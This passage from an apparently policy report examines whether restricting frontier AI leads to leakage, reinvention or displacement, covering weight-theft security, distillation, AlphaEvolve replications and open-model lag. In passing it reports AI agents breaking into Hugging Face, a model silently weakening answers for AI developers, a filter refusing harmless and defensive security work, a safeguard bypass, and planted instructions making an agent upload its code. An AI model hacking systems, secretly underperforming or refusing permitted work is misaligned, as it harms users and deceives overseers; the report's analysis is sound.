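| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on routine operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
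| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Free Press Journal, 2026). Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and that someone should require them to.

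Anthropic's own statements make the rating more credible. In its August risk report, the company acknowledged that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and added that no leading AI developer had reached the required level. According to Protothema's summary of the companies' replies to the December report, Anthropic called for more investment against state-backed threats, and OpenAI said it protects its models with several layers of defense, including AI tools. Neither company disputes the rating in the replies as summarized.

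Reaching a higher security level would slow the companies down. Rosen's list of improvements includes isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting what employees can see, all of which make ordinary research more awkward. In Bostrom's example, a developer with an eight-month lead could spend six months on safety work without losing it. If better security delayed the developer by three months, its lead would shrink to five months. But if it skipped the security, a theft might erase the whole lead at once.

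A low rating describes how easily someone could steal the weights, not whether anyone has. The December accounts report no theft, and no leading developer has publicly confirmed that an intruder took the weights of one of its most advanced models. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks were not thefts by intruders, because the files came from people with permission to hold them.

In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public, who learned of the breach more than a year after it happened. The lack of a confirmed theft of model weights is therefore only modest evidence that none has occurred. A victim may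 not know about a theft or may not disclose it, and a state could run a stolen model in secret.

### Distillation

With distillation, a copier needs only the ability to ask a model questions. It sends many prompts $x_1,\dots,x_m$ to the original model, records the answers $y_1,\dots,y_m$, and trains a model of its own to give similar answers. In the simplest version, training looks for weights $\phi$ that make the recorded answers as likely as possible:

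$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p_\phi(y_i \mid x_i)\right)$$

Here $p_\phi(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the copier's model gives answer $y_i$ to prompt $x_i$. The original model's weights are not in the formula and affect the result only through the answers, so the copier learns how the original behaves on the kinds of prompts the copier sent.

If the prompts are all programming tasks, the new model may become better at programming while learning little about chemistry. It will learn to refuse dangerous requests only if the copier includes such refusals in the training material, so it can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. The copier does not get the original's training code, training data or the private software around it, and also needs a reasonably capable model to start from and the computing power to train it.

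Experiments have produced different results on how much ability passes this way, partly because they tested different things. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the imitations were about as good as ChatGPT. More careful tests showed that the imitations had mostly learned ChatGPT's style and had closed little of the gap in ability, except on tasks well represented in the copied answers.

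The Chinese company DeepSeek had much better results in January 2025, when it distilled its own reasoning model, R1, into smaller models. It used about 800,000 examples, many of which included R1's step-by-step reasoning. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. The same base model solved 47 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it by large-scale trial and error. DeepSeek could use R1's full reasoning because it owned the model. Some commercial developers hide or summarize their models' reasoning, which probably makes the models harder to copy.

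In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that Chinese AI companies were using distillation against leading American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). The White House had also accused China of industrial-scale distillation and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

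The published figures come mostly from the companies that consider themselves victims. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of sending its models more than 16 million queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*, which covered Anthropic's September threat report, gave a figure of 151 million queries that allegedly supplied training material to Alibaba.

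Anthropic's figures deserve some weight because it can see traffic that outsiders cannot. But it competes with the companies it accuses, and the accusation supports both stricter rules against them and an unflattering explanation of their progress. The US agencies also have an interest in keeping America's lead. Outsiders cannot easily check who was behind an account or whether a given query was meant for training.

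Even a correct count of queries would not show how much ability the copier gained. The 151 million queries are almost 190 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to distill R1, so a copier would probably have had enough examples. But many of the answers might be repetitive, wrong or irrelevant to what the copier's model lacked. A better test would compare that model's performance with and without the copied answers, but only the copier can easily run it.

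Distillation could matter for self-modifying code even if the scaffold stays secret. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, and the Mendel Gödel Machine ran on one of them. If Anthropic's allegation is correct, some of Claude's programming ability may end up in weights that anyone can download and combine with a public scaffold. The query count does not prove this for any particular Qwen model. Distillation would not give the copier a private search program, its archive of earlier agents or its tests.

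### Which parts leak most easily

Research ideas are probably the hardest part to contain. Employees remember them after they leave, discuss them in internal forums like the one at OpenAI, and often publish them. But anyone who gets an idea this way still has to turn it into working code.

Scaffolds leak easily because they are small and consist of ordinary text. The source map that exposed Claude Code would fit in a few email attachments. The fairly small Qwen model behind the Mendel Gödel Machine has 35 billion parameters. At two bytes each, its weights take up about 70 gigabytes, nearly 1,200 times as much as the source map. The largest commercial models are probably much bigger. A developer can limit how much data leaves the machines that hold its weights and investigate any large transfer, but a limit low enough to stop a scaffold would interfere with everyday work.

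A self-modifying scaffold's code is also difficult to hide from the scaffold itself. Each of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents needs a readable copy of its own source. If such an agent had an internet connection, it could upload its code by mistake or because an attacker had planted instructions in something it read. Running the agent in an isolated environment lowers this risk, and the finished agents need similar precautions.

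Knowledge about training infrastructure can leak in documents, as it did at Google, but it is less useful on its own. Weights are easier to guard than any of these as long as they stay on the developer's servers, although the reported ratings suggest that a determined state could still get them. A system like Evo² changes its weights as well as its scaffold, so each new version adds another set of weights to protect. Computing power cannot leak as a file, though someone who steals an account may be able to use it for a while.

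In most of the self-modifying systems published so far, the part that rewrites itself is also one of the easiest to steal or leak. A thief who ran it on an open-weight model would not need to steal any weights. Stolen software normally falls behind as the original developer releases new versions, but a thief with a self-modifying scaffold could keep improving the stolen copy, limited by the quality of the model and the money available for testing.

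## How quickly do others build the same thing independently?

Even without a leak, a developer loses exclusivity when someone else builds an equivalent system. How long that takes depends on how much outsiders know about the system and what it costs to build. For one search program similar in design to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a published description was enough for an outsider to build a rough equivalent within a week. Outsiders have taken months or years to build equivalents of large models.

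### AlphaEvolve and its public equivalents

On May 14, 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that improves programs through repeated changes and tests. The company described the design but kept the code. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system runs in a loop:

1. A prompt sampler assembles a prompt for the language models, drawing on earlier programs.
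2. Two Gemini models write new versions. Gemini Flash, the faster one, supplies a wide range of ideas, and Gemini Pro, the stronger one, supplies more considered suggestions.
3. An evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. A database stores the programs, and an evolutionary algorithm picks the ones that go into later prompts.

AlphaEvolve's user typically writes the evaluator, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, so the system suits problems where a computer can check the answer.

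The loop is much like the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and lottery, except that AlphaEvolve's programs do other jobs and don't rewrite AlphaEvolve itself. One of those jobs was part of training Gemini, the model that AlphaEvolve runs on. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made that step 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. If the step took up a fraction $f$ of the training time, then

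$$f\left(1-\frac{1}{1.23}\right)\approx 0.01$$

and $f$ is only about 5 percent, which is why a large improvement to one step had a small effect on the whole. Still, this is a modest case of recursive self-improvement, since the system made it slightly cheaper to train its own successor. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers, on average, 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide.

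The GitHub repository for OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve by the programmer Asankhaya Sharma, was created the day after AlphaEvolve was announced, according to the software index ecosyste.ms. Five days later, in *OpenEvolve* (2025), Sharma described a working system with the same four components as AlphaEvolve and compared the two on a geometry problem.

The problem is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that their radii add up to as much as possible. If circle $i$ has center $(x_i, y_i)$ and radius $r_i$, the program has to solve

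$$\max \sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sqrt{(x_i-x_j)^2+(y_i-y_j)^2}\ \ge\ r_i+r_j \ \text{ for } i \ne j$$

with every circle inside the square. AlphaEvolve had reached 2.635. OpenEvolve's first program placed the circles in rings and scored about 1.87. By generation 100 it had switched to a grid and reached 2.32. The final program handed the problem to a standard numerical optimizer and reached 2.634, within 0.04 percent of AlphaEvolve.

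To get the search past a plateau, Sharma had to run a second phase with a larger population and a new prompt that suggested optimization techniques, the approach the winning program used. According to a later description of the OpenEvolve package, it matched the published result after 460 generations. Sharma was outside Google but needed no special access to models to rebuild its unreleased system. The two models he found best for this problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's own Gemini 2.0 Flash, were both sold to the public.

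Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, described a public system that beat AlphaEvolve's packing four months after AlphaEvolve was announced. The system came from Sakana AI, one of the organizations behind the Darwin Gödel Machine. It found its solution in 150 attempts, whereas earlier systems typically needed thousands. It improved on AlphaEvolve's sum only in the fourth decimal place, so the reduction in attempts matters more than the record.

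ShinkaEvolve needs fewer attempts partly because it wastes fewer of them. Before testing a new program, it compares the code with programs already in its archive. If the new program is nearly identical to one of them, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful, and the system can reject the program without testing it. It also learns during the run which of several language models produces the best changes and uses that one more often.

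Lange and colleagues took several other parts from AlphaEvolve's published description, including the format for edits and the markers that protect code the model must not change. One of their rules for choosing parents is adapted from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Google's decision to keep its code private also helped motivate the project. Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve* presents the work as a response to existing systems that needed too many attempts and whose code was closed.

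The Sakana team also used the program to evolve scaffolds. It found one for competition mathematics that has a model answer each problem as three different experts, review each answer and combine the results, in seven calls. The search ran on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, but the scaffold also raised the scores of three stronger OpenAI models. So by September 2025, anyone could download a program that evolved scaffolds in roughly the way AlphaEvolve evolved algorithms.

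The public versions have not reproduced all of AlphaEvolve's results. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes another open system, reports that its system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems and fell short on the other four. On the same budget, the system did better than OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine, and it also performed well for its cost with open-weight models.

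Nobody outside Google can reproduce the savings in its data centers or in Gemini's training, because that would take Google's scheduler, chips and training code, as well as evaluators that measure improvements to them. AlphaEvolve's algorithms have stayed valuable to Google, which was running them across critical parts of its infrastructure a year after the announcement, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

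Google has since sold AlphaEvolve under structured access. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview for cloud customers in December 2025, and the company made the service generally available in July 2026. OpenEvolve had been public for almost seven months by the time of the preview.

Google probably had exclusive use of AlphaEvolve well before May 2025. The scheduling rule had been in use for over a year when Google announced the system, so AlphaEvolve or an early form of it must have existed by spring 2024. No public equivalent appeared during the year or more that Google kept the system quiet. Once Google published a description, keeping the code private delayed a rough equivalent by six days and a better one by four months. Better models may explain some of this faster replication, since those of early 2024 were much worse at programming.

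### What outsiders know before they start

Someone who rebuilds a system may have a full description of it, or only the news that it works, or no hint at all. The time to reinvention can be divided accordingly:

$$t_{\text{reinvention}} - t_{\text{creation}} = T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{method}} + T_{\text{build}}$$

Here $T_{\text{notice}}$ is the time until others decide the thing is worth attempting, $T_{\text{method}}$ is the time to work out how to do it, and $T_{\text{build}}$ is the time to write the code, obtain computing power and data, and get the system running. In practice the stages overlap. An announcement ends $T_{\text{notice}}$, and a detailed paper removes most of $T_{\text{method}}$. Withholding the code lengthens only $T_{\text{build}}$, which was less than a week for OpenEvolve.

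GPT-2 is an older example of copying from a description. OpenAI announced this language model in February 2019 but released only a small version at first, citing the risk that people would use the full one to produce misleading or abusive text in bulk. It then released larger versions in stages. The GPT-2 paper described the architecture and how OpenAI had collected the training text, by following links that Reddit users had shared and rated well.

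In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, released a model of the same size as the full GPT-2. They had adapted code from a similar public model and rebuilt the data set from OpenAI's description. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000, which Google covered with free credits. Their model came out six months into OpenAI's nine-month staged release of GPT-2, which ended with the full model that November.

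That August, OpenAI also said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had yet publicly released a full-size model. The date of the first public replication is therefore weak evidence of when outsiders first had the capability.

GPT-3 took much longer to spread, although OpenAI published a detailed paper about it in May 2020. Meta gave researchers access to the weights of a comparable model, OPT-175B, in May 2022. Ben Cottier's 2022 study for the research organization Rethink Priorities found that the main obstacles were getting enough computing power and finding people who could run such a large training project. Most of the developers he studied arrived at models of similar ability by changing published methods in the course of their own research, rather than by trying to copy GPT-3 exactly.

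GPT-2 and GPT-3 came from the same company, and both papers described the method well enough for outsiders to use it, so the difference in delay was mostly in $T_{\text{build}}$. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. The delay was much shorter for a company with enough computing power. DeepMind trained Gopher, which was larger than GPT-3, around the end of 2020 but did not announce it until December 2021, so anyone tracking the spread of GPT-3 by public releases would have missed Gopher for about a year.

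Learning only that something is possible can also save a lot of time. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, but gave few details and hid the model's reasoning from users. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which had comparable scores on many tests. The announcement of o1 may not fully explain this speed, because DeepSeek was already working on mathematical reasoning and OpenAI has accused it of distillation, or training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. But rivals at least knew that the approach worked and was worth funding.

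Even without a hint, groups working from the same earlier research may reinvent a system quickly. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper appeared about two weeks after Google announced AlphaEvolve, and its main run had taken two weeks, so its developers must have designed their archive of evolving programs before they could have read about Google's. Both groups could draw on a system Google had published in 2023, in which a language model wrote and improved small functions. A company that keeps its version secret does not slow down a group already working on the same idea.

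### The lag between closed and open models

Researchers have much better data on models than on scaffolds. They can't observe most attempts at reinvention, but they can compare the best open-weight models with earlier closed models. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months over the period from January 1 to May 28, 2026.

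Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, they resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. The open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations.

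That test is generous, and the average lag grows to six months if the open model must score strictly higher. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025. By score alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind when it came out.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why even the longer estimate may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. The leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, and Epoch can include only models with enough public results.

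In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier on hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a particular flaw. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated networks in which the model must carry out a whole attack alone. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven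 months earlier.

AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because the test used only a few networks, none of which had active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It warned that the result did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had shown in April.

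Other measurements suggest a somewhat longer lag. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier across five subject areas. AISI had found the same model only five months behind on its short hacking tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer results from autumn 2026, including one on hacking that used GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

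| Measurement | What it tested | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3 months on average since January 2023 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five subject areas, one open model | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
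| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The differences are too small, and the tests too varied, to show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. A lag of roughly four to eight months fits all the figures for 2026.

A model that is half a year behind can still be useful or dangerous. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that brought Anthropic most of its growth. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair their systems.

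The lag reflects several routes together, though, not only independent reinvention. Developers of open models also read published papers, hire people and, if the accusations by American companies are right, distill closed models on a large scale. Removing routes could not make these developers faster, so any one route alone would take at least as long as the measured lag. If open models are four months behind with some help from distillation, they would be at least four months behind without it. Nobody knows how much longer the lag would be, so stopping distillation could give closed developers a few extra weeks or more than a year.

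The lag also runs from one public release to another. A developer has its model for some time before release, so the exclusivity period is longer than the lag suggests. But other developers include closed rivals, which catch up much faster than open ones. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day in February 2026 with scores of 155.9 and 155.3. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed two weeks later with 156.6. None of these companies had released its model's weights, and none led by even a month on this index. Withholding the weights kept these capabilities from people who wanted their own copy, but it gave no leading company much extra time for safety work.

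### What slows reinvention

Computing power, the obstacle Cottier's study emphasized, still separates the leading companies from most developers of open models. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) combined. A company with less computing power can run fewer experiments and fewer large training runs. American controls on chip exports are meant to widen this gap.

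But latecomers need less computing. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took about $5.8\times10^{24}$ arithmetic operations to train. Its estimate for GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, is $6.6\times10^{25}$, which it labels speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 and GPT-5 scored 150.0, so the later model came close with roughly an eleventh of the computing. Better training methods and distillation could both have contributed. Building a scaffold appears to take even less computing, judging by ShinkaEvolve's 150 attempts.

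Data was easy to replace in 2019, when Gokaslan and Cohen could collect much the same web pages as OpenAI. Companies now say much less about their training data, and some of it comes from customers or paid experts, so a rival cannot gather it from the web. A self-modifying scaffold needs no training data, but it needs tests that show which versions are better. Public benchmarks can serve as those tests for ordinary programming. For a specialized purpose, such as speeding up a particular company's training code, someone has to build the tests, which may take more work than building the search program.

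How quickly others can reproduce a model also depends on unpublished know-how. In June 2019, two months before the Brown graduates, a student in Munich named Connor Leahy announced that he had trained a model the same size as GPT-2 from the same public description. His version performed noticeably worse than the original, and he decided not to release it after talking with OpenAI and others. A paper usually leaves out many small decisions, and a mistake in any of them can worsen the result without producing an error message.

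Much of the know-how for training large models is in keeping a training run going. Meta's published logbook for OPT-175B records two months of hardware failures, unstable training and restarts. Hardware failures alone forced engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. Few companies have published anything similar, so each new team has to learn much of this itself or hire someone who already has.

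Failed experiments are probably the most thoroughly hidden kind of know-how, because researchers rarely write them up and journals rarely want them. Suppose there are $m$ plausible ways to make a system work, only one of them succeeds, and a newcomer tries them in random order. The expected number of attempts is

$$\frac{m+1}{2}$$

If one of 20 equally likely approaches works, a newcomer trying them one by one needs 10.5 attempts on average to find it. That falls to 5.5 if the original developer reveals ten that failed, and to one if it reveals the approach that worked. These savings are large when each attempt is a training run that costs millions of dollars, but they hardly matter when an attempt takes an afternoon with a coding agent.

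A developer of self-modifying code can withhold the record of failed attempts that its search produces, as well as the program itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers published theirs. If a developer kept such logs private, others would have to repeat the same failed attempts, although ShinkaEvolve's developers had to run their own search and still found a better packing than Google's in 150 attempts.

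## Does development move to less cautious firms or states?

Besides leakage and reinvention, critics of restriction worry that development will move elsewhere, especially to people who take fewer precautions. They use "displacement" for four different changes, and each needs its own evidence.

| Change | What would show it | What might have caused it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Users switch to another supplier | Usage by the same customers before and after the restriction | A lower price or a better model elsewhere |
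| Developers relocate | Staff, code and ownership moving to another country | A search for foreign customers or investors |
| Rivals invest more | Budgets, hiring or chip orders that rivals raised because of the restriction | Spending the rivals had already planned |
| Work continues in secret | Later disclosures, or large computing purchases with no matching release | Ordinary commercial secrecy |

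To calculate the displacement rate, let $H$ be the amount of work the restricted developers do and $R$ the amount everyone else does, with a subscript 1 for the world with the restriction and 0 for the world without it. The rate is

$$d = \frac{R_1 - R_0}{H_0 - H_1}$$

Suppose a rule cuts the restricted developers' work from 100 units to 60, and over the same year everyone else's work grows from 200 units to 230. If everyone else would have reached 220 without the rule, the rule caused only 10 units of their growth, and the displacement rate is 10 divided by 40, or 25 percent. Dividing all 30 units of growth by 40 would give 75 percent, but that counts growth that would have happened anyway. Researchers can observe how much work each group does under the rule, but they have to estimate how much each would have done without it.

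The same formula works for usage. A change in usage is usually easier to measure, but it is only indirect evidence about development. Customers who switch give the new supplier money and feedback that may help it build its next system.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its most capable models. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The government lifted the controls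 on June 30, and access returned the next day (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*).

The order gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, though it had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. If so, anyone who wanted that ability could have switched supplier the same evening.

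Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the suspension began. Shen (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* that the company's founder called the American restrictions "deeply regrettable" and pointed to his own model's openness. The company's shares rose, which Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute took as a sign that investors saw the opportunity.

Z.ai could not have built GLM-5.2 in a day, so the suspension did not cause its development. The suspension may have brought the model more users or made it cheaper for Z.ai to raise money for a successor. But a share price reflects what investors expect customers to do. Shen describes developers and businesses reconsidering their dependence on American technology but doesn't give figures on how many moved.

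No public data seem to exist on where Fable 5's users went during those 19 days. Many probably stayed with Anthropic, whose other models kept working. By 10 p.m. on the first evening, the error message for calls to Fable 5 directed programmers to Claude Opus 4.8, according to AI Central's *Grounded*. Those who switched got a weaker model from the same developer. GLM-5.2 was also weaker than Fable 5, judging by AISI's hacking tests.

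Even daily usage figures would be hard to interpret. GLM-5.2 came out just as Fable 5 became unavailable, so a jump in GLM-5.2 use could have come from either event. A better test would be whether customers who had used Fable 5 took up GLM-5.2 faster than similar customers who had not. Only Anthropic and the companies that resell access to many models are likely to have the records to do this.

Later spending data don't settle the matter. In August, figures from the payments company Ramp, reported in 24tv.ua's *Пользователи массово отказываются от лучших продуктов Anthropic в пользу дешевых аналогов*, showed that Fable 5 had stalled at 11 percent of business spending on Anthropic's tools. Businesses were giving routine work to older Claude models or Chinese open-weight ones, reportedly because of price. But Ramp's data cover 70,000 American companies, and foreign customers had the most reason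 to fear another suspension, so a lasting loss of trust might not appear in these figures.

Fable 5 had also changed by the time it returned. International Business Times UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that Anthropic added a filter that blocked more requests, including some harmless programming tasks, and temporarily capped how much subscribers could use the model. One group of testers saw its debugging score fall from 86.2 to 25.9, though nobody has independently verified this. A customer who left in July might have been reacting to the suspension, the filter, the cap or the price.

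A clearer case of a restriction sending a user to a Chinese model came in July, a month after the suspension began. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and Hugging Face's security team asked leading American models for help analyzing the attack. The safeguards on those models blocked the requests. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own servers, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. The safeguards displaced use, and their main effect here was to delay a company defending itself against an attack.

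Fable 5 launched with another restriction that is more closely related to self-modifying code. When it detected that someone was using it to develop advanced language models, it gave weaker answers without telling them. Developers objected within hours. Anthropic kept the limit but apologized and agreed to tell users whenever it passed a request to Opus 4.8. A hidden restriction may cause less displacement at first, because people who don't know about it have no reason to look for another supplier. It can cause more once they find out, because they may begin to doubt answers that were never restricted.

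### Relocation, investment and secrecy

Nineteen days is too short for a company to move abroad. The order did give Anthropic's foreign employees a reason to consider working elsewhere, but there is no public evidence that any left because of it.

Manus, a Chinese startup that makes AI agents, shows that relocation is possible. It moved to Singapore, and in December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes how Chinese authorities then reviewed the deal and had it reversed. Like developers of self-modifying scaffolds, Manus built largely on other companies' models, so it did not have to move a large data center. But it probably moved to find foreign customers and American investment, which makes its move weak evidence that limits on sharing code drive developers abroad. The reversal also shows that a government may still have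 power over a company that has left.

Rivals sometimes invest more after a restriction, but their reasons are usually mixed. In July 2026, Nvidia and partners including Microsoft and IBM formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop shared security tools, arguing that security teams need models they can inspect and run themselves. The timing and the argument are consistent with displacement. However, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also describes an Nvidia coalition to build open models that began in March, before the suspension, and notes that wider use of open models helps Nvidia sell chips. There is no obvious reason to think the members of either group are less careful than the companies whose models they want to replace.

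American technology companies predicted displacement in January 2025, when the Biden administration announced export controls on chips and on the weights of some advanced closed models. The head of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, warned that controls on AI computing would "discourage the use of U.S. technology," according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. The industry had a financial reason to oppose the rule, and the government withdrew it that May, before anyone could check the prediction.

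Secret work is the hardest to measure. AlphaEvolve and Gopher both stayed private for a long time, but not because of any restriction. Companies already keep their work secret for commercial reasons. A rule about who may receive code gives a developer little reason to hide, because it can still build the system lawfully. A ban on building the system would give it a much stronger reason.

### Did American withholding cause the rise of Chinese open models?

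The largest shift that people attribute to restriction is the spread of Chinese open-weight models. In a 2025 study, Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that Chinese models accounted for about 17 percent of Hugging Face downloads over the preceding year and American industry for just under 16 percent. Hugging Face itself counted 41 percent for Chinese open-weight models and 36.5 percent for American ones from February 2025 to February 2026, according to the Manhattan Institute.

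In both counts, Chinese downloads are about a tenth higher than American ones. The two countries together make up about a third of downloads in the first count and over three-quarters in the second. Because the periods overlap by several months, the studies must have classified models differently, and the Chinese share did not actually more than double.

Downloads are also a rough measure of use. An automated system may fetch the same small model thousands of times, while a cloud company can download a large one once and serve it to a million people. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, measures the amount of text the models process. Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2 percent of it in late 2024 and nearly 30 percent at their 2025 peaks. By April 2026, models from Chinese developers handled more than 45 percent. OpenRouter's users are unusually willing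 to switch models, so these figures probably overstate the Chinese share of the whole market.

The Fable 5 suspension cannot explain the rise, because it came two months after April. The more serious claim concerns the leading American companies' longer-standing refusal to release their best weights. The Manhattan Institute argues that American open releases come too irregularly for developers to plan around, and that the leading companies don't even release their older models. A hospital or startup that wants to run a model on its own servers cannot choose Claude. Chinese licenses are also often less restrictive. Among releases above 20 billion parameters, 81 percent of Chinese models came with one of two very permissive licenses, compared with 29 percent of American ones.

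Withholding alone cannot explain the timing. OpenAI and Anthropic were already keeping their leading models closed in late 2024, when the Chinese share on OpenRouter was close to 1 percent. The main change after that was in the quality and number of Chinese models. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025 and OpenAI released those of gpt-oss that August, but Chinese models still came out ahead in Hugging Face's count. The Manhattan Institute would reply that occasional releases are no substitute for a regular schedule, which no leading American company has tried.

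Price is probably a bigger cause. Manhattan Institute itself says that Chinese models "win today largely on price," but it attributes the low price partly to their openness. Anyone with servers can offer an open model, and competition among these hosts pushes the price toward the cost of computing. Closed models don't face this competition, so withholding the weights helps keep their prices up. The price difference is therefore partly a result of withholding. Chinese state subsidies, which Manhattan Institute also mentions, are a separate explanation.

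Chinese companies had their own reasons to publish weights. ChinaTalk describes openness as the strategy of fast followers, who gave up revenue for trust, recognition and users around the world. Chinese companies might well have published weights even if American companies had released more, since a newcomer with less computing power would still need a way to attract developers.

American firms that withheld their weights probably left unmet demand, and lower prices and a deliberate strategy helped Chinese firms meet it. In the formula, $R_0$ would have been high anyway. The figures are also much better evidence of where people get models than of where companies build them. None of the counts shows that a Chinese laboratory started a project because an American one kept its weights private.

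### China's draft controls

A restriction might also lead other countries or companies to adopt their own. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. The proposal would ban exports of six and require a license to export the other 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

Exporting a large model's core technology, including its weights, source code and architecture, would require a license if the model met any of three tests.

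| Test | Threshold | Chinese models above it in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations | None released; the largest used about $2\times10^{25}$ |
| Size | 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max |
| Rank | Global top 10 on measures such as performance, usage or safety | Unclear, because the draft names no ranking body |

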